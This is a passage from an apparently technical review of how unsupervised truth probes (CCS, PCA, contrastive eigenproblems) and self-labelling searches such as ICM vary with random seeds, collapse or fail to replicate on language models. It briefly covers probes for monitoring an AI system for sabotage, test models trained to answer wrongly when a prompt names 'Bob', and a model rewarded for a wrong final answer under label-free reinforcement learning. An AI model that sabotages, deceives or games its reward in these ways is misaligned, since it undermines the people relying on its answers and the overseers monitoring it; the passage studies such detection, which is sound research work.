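The shifted cut-off lowers accuracy even if the method has found the truth direction. It doesn't affect AUROC over questions, because every question's score moves by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. The smaller spread is more serious because it makes truth less salient. A distractor that was weaker than truth in an equal mix may now be stronger, and the method may find it instead.

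The forum post tested the effect of label imbalance by removing either "Yes" or "No" questions from datasets used by Burns and colleagues. On film reviews, both accuracy and AUROC fell considerably once the split reached 20/80. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off, so its fall suggests that the shifted cut-off was not the only problem. On RTE, the decline was smaller and became considerable only at 10/90. CCS is often close to chance on RTE, so its accuracy may have had less room to fall.

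In 2026, Canavan and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B with GSM8K solutions, varied the share of correct solutions from 0% to 100%, and measured AUROC on a test set. With only correct solutions, CCS and PCA probes did significantly worse than with an equal mix, as expected. With only incorrect solutions, they did as well as with the equal mix or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising, and it conflicts with the calculation above, which is symmetrical and so predicts failure in both cases.

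A possible explanation is that incorrect solutions vary more than correct ones in how clearly the model represents them as wrong or right. Suppose the difference along the truth direction is −3 for a solution with an obvious error and −1 for one with a subtle error. Subtracting the average of −2 leaves −1 and +1, so the truth direction still has a large spread and a probe can find it. If two correct solutions both have a difference of +2, subtracting their average leaves zero for both. One could test this by using labels to find the truth direction and comparing the spread along it for correct and incorrect solutions.

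The result may not help where unsupervised methods would be most useful. A company monitoring an AI system for sabotage would have mostly harmless examples, so its data would resemble the case with only correct solutions. Canavan and colleagues tested this kind of imbalance on their computer-command task with training sets in which 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. No method that learned from these sets exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 on either Llama 3.1 8B or 70B. The easy-to-hard probe, which is not trained on the imbalanced data, reached 0.87 on the 70B model but 0.67 on the 8B model.

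Even these scores may be too high. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones, so a probe could gain some accuracy by detecting which model wrote the commands.

Exactly balancing the training set requires labels, which unsupervised methods are supposed to do without. Canavan and colleagues suggest rebalancing it with rough labels from a weak classifier such as zero-shot prompting, but they did not test this. They warn that this approach could fail if the weak classifier follows a distractor. Rebalancing would also be difficult if the data contained almost no malicious examples.

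### How the choices multiply

Each setting multiplies the number of candidate probes. Nine prompt wordings, 32 layers and two token positions give 576 combinations, and ten seeds for each would give 5,760 probes. More seeds for one combination improve the estimate of its hit rate but give no information about the other 575. The user also doesn't know the balance of right and wrong answers, which can affect every combination.

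Nothing in the unlabelled data shows which combination of prompt, layer and token position is right, even when all the seeds agree. On number comparisons, all 30 of Schouten and Bloem's CCS runs scored 92% at the full stop. Reading one token earlier would have given 100%, but a user without labels could not have learned this from the agreement between runs.

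## How self-labelling searches diverge and collapse

A CCS run usually involves one random choice, the probe's starting weights. An ICM run involves hundreds of successive random choices, and each label it adds becomes evidence for the next. Chance can therefore affect the result at more points, although the search can also revise labels it got wrong.

### The score

ICM needs a pretrained language model, a set of unlabelled statements, and a few rules about which labels contradict each other. It gives each set of labels $D$ a score:

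$$U(D) = \alpha \cdot P(D) - I(D)$$

The first term, $P(D)$, is the mutual predictability, which measures how well the model can infer each label from all the others. To compute it, the search takes one statement at a time, puts the other statements and their labels into the prompt as examples, and records the probability that the model gives to the statement's current label. $P(D)$ is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

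$$P(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled statements})$$

The second term, $I(D)$, counts contradictions between labels. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the terms, and Wen and colleagues start with $\alpha = 50$.

At that weight, contradictions lower the score very little. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so it subtracts 2 points per pair, about as much as the score would drop if a single label's probability fell from 90% to 86.5%. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score still left many contradictions, so they added a separate repair step.

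### The search, step by step

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. **Start.** The search picks eight statements at random, gives them random labels and repairs any contradictions.
2. **Pick a statement.** It draws a statement at random, which may already have a label. Unlabelled statements that a rule links to labelled ones are much more likely to come up, for example by a factor of 100.
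3. **Label it.** The statement gets whichever label the model finds more probable, given the current labels.
4. **Repair contradictions.** The search picks a contradictory pair at random, tries every consistent combination of labels for it, and keeps the best one if it raises the score. It repeats this up to a fixed number of times.
5. **Accept or reject.** If the new set of labels has a higher score than the old one, the search keeps it. If the score has dropped by $d$, the search keeps the new set with probability $e^{-d/T}$.

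Steps 2 to 5 then repeat. The temperature $T$ controls how readily the search accepts a worse set, and it falls as the step number $n$ grows:

$$T = \max\!\left(0.01,\ \frac{10}{1 + 0.99 \ln n}\right)$$

Accepting some worse sets helps the search escape a poor set of labels that no single change would improve. With this formula, the chance of accepting a drop of 5 points is 61% at the first step, 6% at step 100 and 3% at step 500, when the search still accepts a drop of 1 point about half the time. The temperature falls so slowly that it would never reach the minimum of 0.01 in practice.

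These figures follow the published formulas, but implementations may scale the score differently. For example, *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) reports coherence scores of about 100 to 150, even though a sum of log-probabilities cannot be positive.

Chance affects the eight starting statements and their labels, the order in which later statements come up, which contradiction is repaired first, and whether a worse set is accepted. The labelling itself is not random, because step 3 always takes the more probable label. The order of the examples in the prompt may also cause variation, since a language model's answer can depend on it. The experimenter can also adjust $\alpha$. Wen and colleagues sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search rejected too many labels, basing the decision on the search's speed, not on validation data.

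### How an early error spreads or disappears

Suppose one of the random starting labels marks "22+59=237" as "True". The search is then likely to pick "22+59=81" soon, because a rule links the two. If the model labels this sum "True" as well, the labels contradict each other, and the repair step compares the alternatives. If most of the other labels fit correct arithmetic, making 81 true and 237 false gives the highest score, which corrects the error. If several other wrong sums are also labelled "True", keeping 237 true and making 81 false may score higher, which adds a second error that supports the first.

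Wen and colleagues repair contradictions before comparing scores, so a new label can lead the search to change older ones. Without this step, a correct label that contradicted several existing errors would often lower the score, and the search would reject it.

A different kind of error is an imbalance between the labels. Language models tend to repeat the label that is most common among their examples. As a simple model, suppose that the content of a statement moves the log-odds of "True" by $+e$ if it is true and $-e$ if it is false, and that the examples move them by $2.5(2s-1)$, where $s$ is the share of examples labelled "True". If the examples have the larger effect, the next label matches the majority whether or not the statement is true. This enlarges the majority, so every later label matches it too. The table shows how often eight random labels are already unbalanced enough for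 this to happen.

| Strength of evidence, $e$ | Share of one label needed for collapse | Random starts past that point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | over 90% | 0.8% |
| 1 | over 70% | 29% |
| 0.5 | over 60% | 73% |

Collapse is therefore rare when the model is confident about each statement's label and common otherwise. Runs that start closer to balance can also drift past the threshold later.

The score does not prevent this. Suppose there are 256 statements in 128 pairs, and exactly one statement in each pair is true. If the model gives each correct label a probability of 80%, the correct labels score $50 \times 256 \times \ln 0.8 \approx -2{,}856$. If every statement is labelled "True" and the model gives each label a probability of 99%, the score is about −129 for predictability and −256 for contradictions, so these useless labels score much higher, at −385 in total.

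The rules can help only if they act early. In a balanced set, repairing a pair lowers the score only slightly. Once nearly every label is "True", the model might give "False" a probability of 1%. Changing one label would then lower the score by about 230 points, while removing the contradiction would add only 2, so the repair step would leave the contradiction in place. This is a good reason to give linked statements priority. With the weight of 100 in the example above, the first statement chosen after the start is the partner of a labelled one about three times in four.

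Labels can also predict each other well even when the set as a whole is improbable. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) compares mutual predictability with coherence, the probability that the model assigns to the whole set of labels. Suppose two questions each have two ordinary answers and one strange one. The model assigns 1% probability to both answers being strange, 0% to exactly one being strange, and splits the other 99% evenly over the four ordinary combinations. Each strange answer then predicts the other perfectly, while an ordinary answer predicts the other with only 50% probability. The strange pair therefore has the highest possible mutual predictability, even though its coherence is only 1%, against about 25% for each ordinary pair. A consistent set of wrong labels could score highest in ICM for the same reason.

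Given enough time, the result of a search of this general kind should stop depending on where the search started. Qiu and colleagues prove this for a related method, which repeatedly redraws one answer at random given all the others, but they warn that the starting point's influence can take very long to disappear at low temperatures. Wen and colleagues report that ICM takes an average of only two to four steps per labelled statement, which leaves little time for that influence to fade.

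### The evidence for stability

Wen and colleagues report the mean and spread of test accuracy over three runs. The table compares the results for ICM, in percent, with those for the same models using the datasets' own labels. The gender task is to decide which of two blog posts a man wrote.

| Dataset | ICM labels | Dataset labels |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 ± 0.8 | 78.1 ± 0.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 ± 0.6 | 92.0 ± 1.0 |
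| Gender | 79.7 ± 0.4 | 80.5 ± 0.3 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 ± 0.7 | 65.5 ± 0.6 |

Each of Alpaca's dataset labels comes from a single human annotator, which may explain why ICM did better there. Overall, the spreads are no larger for ICM than for fixed labels, so the search seems to have added hardly any variation. However, it is unclear whether each run repeated the whole search or only the training on its labels. If the runs repeated only the training, the spreads don't measure variation in the search. Even if they repeated the whole search, a method that often fails could still produce three good runs, as explained earlier.

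Wen and colleagues were sceptical of their own results because they were so close to those obtained with real labels. They repeated the experiment on several datasets and ran it from a file that contained no labels. One of them also replicated the findings with separate code on the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They then tested whether bad starting labels could ruin a run, using TruthfulQA and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Random starting labels gave about the same average accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variation. Starting with eight wrong labels lowered accuracy moderately but did not cause a collapse. The number of starting labels mattered more. With none, the model had too little information about the task, and its accuracy was close to chance. Starting with a label on every statement, either random or from the model's unaided guesses, often trapped the search in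 a poor solution.

This experiment varied whether the starting labels were correct, but not whether they were balanced. Eight wrong labels on a mixture of true and false statements still include both "True" and "False". In the simple model above, eight identical labels would be far more dangerous, even if they were all correct.

Removing the consistency rules made the results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, because the search rarely gave every statement the same label. On Alpaca, it almost always collapsed to a single label. Wen and colleagues conclude that the rules often do little to raise the best achievable accuracy but reduce the variance by preventing collapse. The difference between the datasets fits the simple model. Without examples, the base model was right on about 60% of TruthfulQA statements and 50% of Alpaca comparisons, so its evidence on Alpaca was probably weaker.

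The TruthfulQA figures may also be partly due to leaked labels. According to a 2026 post by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, the rule for this dataset requires two answers to the same question to share a label exactly when their correct labels match. If a question has several false answers and one is obviously false, the rule passes the correct label on to the others. A user without labels could not apply this rule. It would also make runs look more stable than they should, because one easy answer can determine the labels for a whole group.

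### The failed replication

Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reproduce the Alpaca and gender results with the official ICM code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On gender, it reached about 65%, then gradually declined to about 60%. The ICM authors confirmed that the hyperparameters matched those used for the published results, and other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues of similar problems. Unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely explanation, since Fabien Roger is an author of both studies.

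Accuracy on Alpaca probably fell because the search replaced correct labels with wrong ones or added new labels that were mostly wrong. If the first labels were 75% correct and the later ones were random, the average would have stayed above 50%, though it could have come close if the peak came when the set was still very small. Such replacements or additions would fit a search in which errors had begun to reinforce each other. A final accuracy near 50% would also fit a collapse to one label.

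On gender, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% accuracy when they asked the model without any examples, 10 points above the best their ICM run achieved. Part of this gap may come from the prompt. The official code leaves a space at the end of each prompt, which biases a Llama model towards continuing with a number instead of a word. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly when the prompt had no examples, and more when it had randomly labelled ones. But the original experiments apparently had the same flaw, so it does not explain why the replication failed.

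An unnoticed difference in setup seems more likely than bad luck to explain why the two studies disagree. A method that sometimes fails can still succeed three times in a row, but here the method failed on two datasets, and other groups had trouble too. Many more runs with the same code would show how much of the disagreement is due to the seed.

Such runs are slow because the search must recompute the probability of every label in the set to check one new label. The total number of model queries therefore grows with the square of the number of statements. At two steps per label, 256 statements require roughly 65,000 queries, and eight times as many statements would require 64 times as many. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four high-end graphics processors to label 256 statements with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Mahbub and colleagues report four to six hours per run.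 At that speed, 30 runs one after another would take five to eight days.

### Why stopping at the peak needs labels

The Alpaca run would have been a success if it had stopped at its peak, when 75% of its labels were correct. A graph of accuracy over time shows when to stop, but drawing it requires the correct labels. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore argue that reporting the peak would be unfair for an unsupervised method, especially since accuracy was high only briefly.

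The score is not an obvious substitute for accuracy. The search accepts every change that raises the score and rarely accepts one that lowers it much, so the score may well have risen while accuracy fell. In the earlier example, the score was much higher for a collapsed set of labels than for the correct ones.

Results from Qiu and colleagues indicate how much the stopping point can matter. They ran their related method on GSM8K from 100 seeds. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote its own answers and used them as examples over 40 rounds. With the best setting, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% by the last round. The average of each run's best round was 45.9%, so using labels to pick that round would have almost doubled the improvement.

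Some of that difference is luck, as it is when choosing the best of many layers. The best round was round 20 on average, but the standard error of 1.6 rounds over 100 seeds implies a standard deviation of 16 rounds. Individual peaks were therefore scattered across nearly the whole run, so always stopping at round 20 would miss many of them. Qiu and colleagues recommend early stopping to prevent excessive optimization, but they assume the user can measure accuracy or another desired property.

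They also found a partial remedy that needs no labels. Preliminary runs that used only the latest answers as examples occasionally collapsed, and results varied much more across seeds. Drawing half of the new answers, on average, from the model's original prompt reduced both problems, probably because errors in one round then had less influence on the next.

### Later uses of ICM

Other researchers have since used ICM successfully. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied it to everyday moral judgments with four models, and its labels were at least 81% accurate for each. Mahbub and colleagues used it to infer how people from particular countries or political groups would answer survey questions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model performed about as well when its examples had inferred labels as when they had real ones,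 with test accuracies of 71.7% and 71.2% on questions about global opinion. The smallest of their six models, OLMo-3-7B, did worse with ICM examples than with none on three of four datasets.

These successes show that other teams can make the method work, but they give little evidence of how often it fails. Mahbub and colleagues repeated each search from several seeds and kept the labels with the highest score, so a failed run would usually not appear in their results. They used the same settings throughout, but warn that very different tasks may need new ones.

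Another of their experiments shows how much a small change can affect the search's result. For Nigeria, one of the countries with the poorest results, they fixed one label to the correct answer in each of four subsets of the data and ran the search again with the same seed and settings. The final labels were 92%, 79% or 61% accurate, depending on which of three methods they used to choose the questions. The most accurate labels came from fixing the question on which the model had been least certain, perhaps because such a label can influence many others.

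*Replication of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)*, a code repository by mychiffonn, contains a smaller replication that omits the repair of contradictions. Four runs on 100 TruthfulQA examples agreed closely, with accuracies between 56% and 60%, but all were much worse than the original results. It is hard to say why, because the replication also used a different model.

### Bootstrapping as a cheaper alternative

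Shrivastava and colleagues also asked which parts of ICM are necessary, and found that much of its benefit comes from showing the model what the task looks like. On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought accuracy to within one point of prompting with correct labels. On GSM8K, four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about 10 points, to about 61%, while correct labels gave up to 68%. The same effect may also explain why ICM can still work when it starts with eight wrong labels.

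To close the remaining gap, they used bootstrapping, in three rounds:

1. The model labels the statements without any examples.
2. It labels them again, with eight of its first answers as examples in each prompt.
3. It gives its final answers with 128 of the second-round answers as examples.

On TruthfulQA, every round brought accuracy closer to that of prompting with correct labels. On GSM8K, accuracy took at least two rounds to improve much, and on Alpaca it rose little because random labels already worked well. On gender, one round was enough to match correct labels. Adding more rounds or more examples in the last round improved accuracy by at most one or two points.

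Bootstrapping has fewer ways to go wrong than ICM because it starts from the model's own answers instead of random labels and has no random acceptance step. It still chooses the examples for each prompt at random, but with only two or three rounds, an error has little time to spread. The compute required grows in proportion to the number of statements, and labelling 1,000 of them with up to 128 examples takes about 40 minutes.

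Wen and colleagues found that starting ICM from the model's unaided answers often trapped the search, yet bootstrapping starts the same way and works. One difference is that ICM changes only one or two labels at a time, while the influence of all the other labels tends to keep them unchanged. Bootstrapping replaces every label in each round, so errors persist only if the model makes them again.

Shrivastava and colleagues tried two additions. The first kept only the most confident answers as examples, which helped on TruthfulQA after one round but was little better than ordinary bootstrapping after more rounds. The second made answers to the same question consistent between rounds. For example, if several GSM8K solutions gave different results, only the one with the highest confidence could be "True". Training on the model's unaided answers after this correction almost matched training on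 correct labels for GSM8K and Alpaca, but not for TruthfulQA.

These results come from balanced datasets without a strong distractor. On harder datasets, Canavan and colleagues found that no method they tested, including bootstrapping, was reliable. Methods that use less compute can match ICM on the original benchmarks, so ICM's success on them is weak evidence that its search is needed.

### Collapse when the model trains on its own labels

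The methods described so far leave the model unchanged while it produces labels. Shrivastava and colleagues also tried iterative fine-tuning, in which the model trains on its labels, produces new ones and trains again. This worked well on small training sets. They then tried the full GSM8K and Alpaca training sets, which are more than ten times as large. The extra data raised accuracy by about 10 points when the labels were correct, but when the model trained on its own labels, accuracy mostly stayed the same or collapsed to between 50% and 55% within one or two passes through the data.

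Producing all the labels once, before training, prevented the collapse. This suggests that feedback between training and labelling caused it, not the quality of the first labels. But fixed labels taken from the model's unaided answers worked significantly worse on small sets, and larger sets still brought no improvement for the other methods.

A variant of ICM for large datasets also trains on its own labels. It starts from a model's unaided answers and divides the data into several parts. For each part, it trains a copy of the model on the other parts and uses that copy to relabel the part left out. A copy therefore cannot memorize a wrong label and return it, but errors shared by all the parts can still reinforce each other. Wen and colleagues used this variant to label 5,000 pairs of responses with the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a reward model, which scores responses,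 on these labels and used it to train a chat assistant that on average matched one trained with human labels.

Reinforcement learning without labels can collapse in a similar way. In a common version, the model answers each problem several times and is rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that accuracy rose and then fell in nearly all the settings they tried, and even their most stable setup collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an extreme example, in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model worked out the right answer to two science problems but gave 0 as its final answer to both and received full reward. He and colleagues also found that collapse depended heavily on the number of problems. In three seeds each,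 they saw no collapse with 32 problems and a collapse every time with 512. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes this to the parameters that problems share. As the number of problems grows, each has less influence on the parameters specific to it, but a parameter that pushes all answers in the same direction is reinforced by every problem. A small common bias then has more time to grow before the individual answers become firm. If the same mechanism operates in iterative fine-tuning, it would help explain why that method collapsed only on the larger training sets.

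## Closed-form probes and averaging over many runs

CCS results depend on the seed because training starts from random weights and stops at whichever local minimum of the loss it reaches. One way to avoid this is to choose an objective with a single best direction that linear algebra can compute exactly (a closed-form solution). Another is to combine the answers of many different probes. Both methods make the result more repeatable, but they don't ensure that it is correct.

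### Why the PCA probe needs no starting point

Let $w$ be a direction of length 1, and let $s_i^+$ and $s_i^-$ be the scores of the two halves of pair $i$ along it, after the usual subtraction of averages. The PCA probe maximizes the average squared difference between these scores:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i^+ - s_i^-)^2 = w^\top M w$$

Here $M$ is the covariance matrix of the pair differences, which records how strongly each two coordinates vary together. At the best direction, a very small turn in any direction leaves the value practically unchanged. With the length of $w$ fixed at 1, this condition becomes

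$$M w = \lambda w$$

The directions that satisfy this equation are the eigenvectors of $M$. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue $\lambda$ equals the spread of the pair differences along it. The best direction is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and computing it requires no random start.

The other eigenvectors satisfy the same equation, but a search would not get stuck at them. In the earlier two-feature example with a distractor 1.5 times as salient as truth, turning 10 degrees from truth towards the distractor raises the spread from 4 to 4.15, whereas the same turn made the CCS loss worse. PCA eliminates seed variance by leaving only one basin, and in this example it removes the basin for truth.

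On ordinary datasets, the PCA probe is only slightly less accurate than CCS. Farquhar and colleagues cite Emmons (2023), who observed that it reaches roughly 97–98% of CCS's accuracy in the original experiments. The averages given earlier, 70.1% and 71.2%, give a slightly higher ratio of 98.5%. These ratios slightly overstate the PCA probe's performance because guessing already gives 50%. Measured from that baseline, the probe achieves 95% of CCS's gain. However, CCS had ten attempts at each score and the PCA probe had one. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the two methods make similar predictions, which supports their view that the consistency requirement adds little.

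The averages don't show some large differences between models. In the results of Burns and colleagues, the PCA probe was better than CCS on RoBERTa (65.7% against 62.1%) but much worse on T0 (65.3% against 77.6%), which the averages exclude. Burns and colleagues also tried bimodal salience search, which looks for a direction along which the pair differences form two tight clusters. It reached 79.0% on T0, so T0 probably had a well-separated truth direction that was not the direction of greatest variance. This method still depends on the random seed, because it starts from 20 random directions and keeps the result with the lowest loss.

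### The contrastive eigenproblem

The PCA objective looks unrelated to consistency, but expanding the square shows a connection:

$$(s^+ - s^-)^2 = \underbrace{(s^+)^2 + (s^-)^2}_{\text{spread}} \;+\; \underbrace{(-2\,s^+ s^-)}_{\text{opposition}}$$

Spread is large when the scores are far from zero, much as the confidence term of CCS requires. Opposition is large when a statement and its negation have large scores with opposite signs, as they should. EleutherAI used this decomposition to argue that the PCA probe has a better theoretical basis than it first appears to.

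The PCA probe adds the two quantities, so a direction with enough spread can score highest without any opposition. Schouten and Bloem wanted the opposition to be large compared with the spread, and they tried two objectives for this. Difference-relative contrast (DRC) subtracts the spread from the PCA objective, which leaves only the opposition. Ratio-relative contrast (RRC) divides the opposition by the spread.

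Three made-up directions show how the criteria differ. The numbers are averages per pair.

| Direction | Scores of the two halves | Spread | Opposition | PCA | DRC | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 and −1, or the reverse | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Strong feature unrelated to the pairing | ±2 each, with equal signs in half the pairs | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Faint contrast | 0.1 and −0.1, or the reverse | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1 |

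PCA selects the strong but irrelevant feature, while DRC selects truth. RRC correctly gives the irrelevant feature a value of 0 but cannot distinguish truth from the faint contrast.

Both criteria lead to eigenproblems. Let $X^+$ be the matrix with one row of adjusted activations for each "Yes" text, and $X^-$ the matching matrix for the "No" texts. Summed over all pairs, the opposition along $w$ is $-2\,(X^+w)^\top(X^-w)$. Maximizing it at fixed length gives

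$$-\big(X^{+\top}X^- + X^{-\top}X^+\big)\,w = \lambda\, w$$

and maximizing the ratio gives

$$-\big(X^{+\top}X^- + X^{-\top}X^+\big)\,w = \lambda\,\big(X^{+\top}X^+ + X^{-\top}X^-\big)\,w.$$

In both cases the solution is the eigenvector with the largest $\lambda$.

Schouten and Bloem had hoped to get two different directions from this. A classifier needs the direction along which the scores of the two halves cancel when added. The other direction is the one along which the activations of a true statement would have to move for the model to treat it as false. The two can differ when truth correlates with another feature. The classifier's direction requires a small sum $s^+ + s^-$, and the other requires a large difference $s^+ - s^-$. The square of the sum is spread minus opposition, and the square of the difference is spread plus opposition. Once the spread is subtracted, both requirements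 reduce to maximizing the opposition and give the same direction. The ratio version has the same limitation.

DRC also has a geometric meaning. Imagine a flat mirror through the origin, perpendicular to $w$. The reflection of $x^-$ is $x^- - 2ws^-$, and its squared distance from $x^+$ is

$$\lVert x^+ - x^- + 2w s^- \rVert^2 = \lVert x^+ - x^- \rVert^2 + 4\,s^+ s^-.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $w$, so maximizing the opposition also places the mirror where each text's reflection is closest to its partner.

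### Accuracy compared with CCS

Schouten and Bloem tested the two criteria, DRC and RRC, on the same nine datasets and two token positions as CCS. Where every CCS seed gave the same accuracy, both criteria came within two points of that accuracy. They also avoided the PCA probe's failures at the full stop. For example, both scored 99% there on city locations.

Where CCS was unstable, their accuracies fell between those of the worst and best seeds. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of these cases.

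| Dataset and token | Worst to best CCS seed | PCA | DRC | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, full stop | 48–94 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| SNLI, answer | 49–90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| SNLI, full stop | 81–93 | 81 | 87 | 87 |
| RTE, full stop | 45–68 | 58 | 58 | 56 |
| COPA, answer | 51–68 | 54 | 53 | 52 |
| RTE, answer | 46–61 | 49 | 50 | 50 |

DRC is clearly a better choice than CCS on EntailmentBank and SNLI for someone who can run a method only once and cannot check the result. It scores a few points below the best CCS seeds but removes the risk of getting a probe that performs at chance. It also beats the average CCS run, by 7 points on EntailmentBank at the full stop and by 11 on SNLI at the answer.

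On COPA and RTE at the answer, DRC is slightly worse than the average CCS run. The direction that best meets DRC's criterion is not the truth direction, so DRC fails to find the truth direction every time, while a few CCS seeds get closer to it. An exact solution has a hit rate of either 0% or 100% on a given dataset, and without labels the user doesn't know which.

The best CCS seeds on SNLI also reach 90% accuracy, well above DRC's 82%, probably because several directions carry part of the answer. At the answer token, the first and third principal components of the pair differences each classify SNLI with 77% accuracy. A trained probe can combine them in whatever proportion lowers its loss, and some combinations will classify better than any single eigenvector.

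RRC can also lack a unique best direction on small datasets. If the activations have more dimensions than there are texts, some directions usually make every pair cancel exactly, and all of these directions reach the maximum ratio of 1. The result then depends on how the software breaks the tie. DRC is less prone to such ties because a direction must also have large scores to do well.

### Adding paraphrases

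EleutherAI developed a closed-form method called VINC-S (variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision), partly because CCS can require many trials to produce a good probe. It builds on the idea that rewording a statement should not change whether it is true. The experimenter writes several paraphrases of each statement, and the method penalizes directions along which their scores differ:

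$$\alpha \cdot \text{spread} + \gamma \cdot \text{opposition} - \beta \cdot \text{variation between paraphrases} + \sigma \cdot \text{separation of labelled examples}$$

The experimenter chooses the four weights. The method computes spread and opposition from the average activations of each group of paraphrases. The last term is optional and needs some labels. Every term is quadratic in $w$, so the best direction is again the top eigenvector of a matrix. The method reduces to the PCA probe when spread and opposition have equal weight and the other terms have none, and it is essentially DRC when only opposition has weight. EleutherAI used labels to fix the sign, because an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary.

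The tests used models trained to answer truthfully when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". EleutherAI trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on harder questions with "Bob" in it. This is demanding because the probe must track the right answer while the model gives a wrong one.

The differences were small. Averaged over all layers, with a uniform template around the paraphrases, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648 and the PCA-like setting reached 0.611. Using the difference between the average activations of labelled true and false statements gave 0.63. All the top-scoring settings included the spread term and left out the opposition term. EleutherAI concluded that paraphrases "might be slightly useful" and called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

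These results fit poorly with Schouten and Bloem's argument, since DRC keeps only the opposition term, which EleutherAI found harmful across layers, and drops the spread term, which EleutherAI found important. But Schouten and Bloem tested on the same kind of text they trained on, while EleutherAI tested transfer to a context where the model behaves differently. EleutherAI also warned that the activations in its contrast pairs were unlike those the models had produced during their special training. Neither study shows which criterion would work best on a new task.

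Paraphrases can remove some distractors but not others. A feature that depends on wording, such as punctuation, should vary between paraphrases and incur the penalty. A statement's political leaning and a professor's endorsement of an answer normally survive rewording, so the penalty would treat them the same way as truth.

### Eigenvalues as a diagnostic

An eigenproblem returns a list of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the halves of the pairs oppose each other along it. Schouten and Bloem propose using this list to check a dataset without labels. The first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest if the halves differ in only one feature, while several eigenvalues should be large if several features change.

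Among the ten largest DRC eigenvalues at the answer token, one stood out clearly for the Amazon reviews and two for COPA, while the values for SNLI declined gradually. CCS was unreliable on the datasets with flatter spectra.

This pattern makes sense if each strong contrast has its own basin, since CCS then has several places to end up. A flat list also weakens the exact solution, in a way that rerunning it on the same data would not reveal. Suppose the two largest eigenvalues are $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and that drawing a different sample of questions adds a small cross-term $\varepsilon$ between their directions. The top eigenvector then turns by an angle $\theta$, where

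$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the top eigenvector turns by less than 4 degrees when the eigenvalues are 10 and 2, but by 32 degrees when they are 10 and 9.5. The exact solution removes the randomness of the starting weights but not that of the data, so a user would need to repeat the calculation on different samples to see how stable the result is.

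The diagnostic has only been tried on nine datasets, at one layer of one model, and no one has established how large the gap should be. More importantly, a dominant eigenvalue shows that there is one main contrast, but that contrast may not be truth. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment where every unsupervised method followed Alice's explicit opinion, one eigenvalue would probably have dominated just as it did for the Amazon reviews.

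### What the directions mean on COPA

After the diagnostic has revealed more than one contrast, much work remains to identify what each one tracks. Of the two leading DRC directions on COPA described earlier, the first tracks whether an answer is pleasant and predicts the correct choice with 53% accuracy, while the second reaches 70%. The first direction's low accuracy showed that it was not tracking which choice was more plausible, but did not show what it was tracking.

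To find out what the direction was tracking instead, Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores along it. In all ten they list, the choice with the higher score describes something worse. In two of these choices, a girl who wanted her parents' approval ran away from home, and a scientist conducting an experiment fabricated her data. By common sense, the worse option is also the right answer in three of the ten, as when a smoke alarm goes off because someone burnt dinner, so the direction follows sentiment whether or not the answer is right. For neutral choices, such as whether pressing the gas pedal made a car accelerate or its door open, both scores were close to zero.

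The first principal component of the pair differences has 54% accuracy and the second has 71%, the same pattern as the DRC directions. RTE may be similar, since its first principal component at the answer reaches only 49% and its second 68%, although Schouten and Bloem did not investigate what the first one represents. These results are unlikely to come from trying several directions and reporting the luckiest, because 70% accuracy on a test set of 200 questions would be more than five standard errors above chance.

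The model therefore represented the answers to many COPA questions, and the eigenproblem separated them from sentiment. But a person had to read the examples to recognise sentiment, and Schouten and Bloem needed labels to show that the second direction predicted the right answers. Reading examples would be harder for a feature that people cannot judge, and unsupervised methods are meant to help in such cases. The second direction may also be slightly inaccurate, because DRC's eigenvectors are always perpendicular to each other. If the model's truth and sentiment directions are not perpendicular, the second eigenvector cannot match the truth direction exactly.

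An experimenter can build a competing feature into the data. Schouten and Bloem wrote four versions of each statement about city locations, with the correct or an incorrect country and with or without "not". They then ran DRC on all six pairings of the four versions. The first direction separated true statements from false ones. The second separated them by whether the statement would be true without the "not", and the third by whether "not" was present. This works well for negation, which is easy to add to a sentence, but the experimenter has to think of the competing feature in advance.

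### When averaging helps

Averaging leaves random variation in the individual runs but is meant to cancel it in the combined result. For example, a researcher could train 101 probes, fix their signs correctly and take a majority vote on each question. Whether this works depends on whether the failed runs agree with each other.

- If 20 probes find truth and the other 81 give unrelated random answers, the random votes mostly cancel. The vote is right on about 99% of questions, although four out of five probes are useless.
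- If each probe finds truth with probability 60% and the same distractor otherwise, the vote follows truth in 98% of such experiments.
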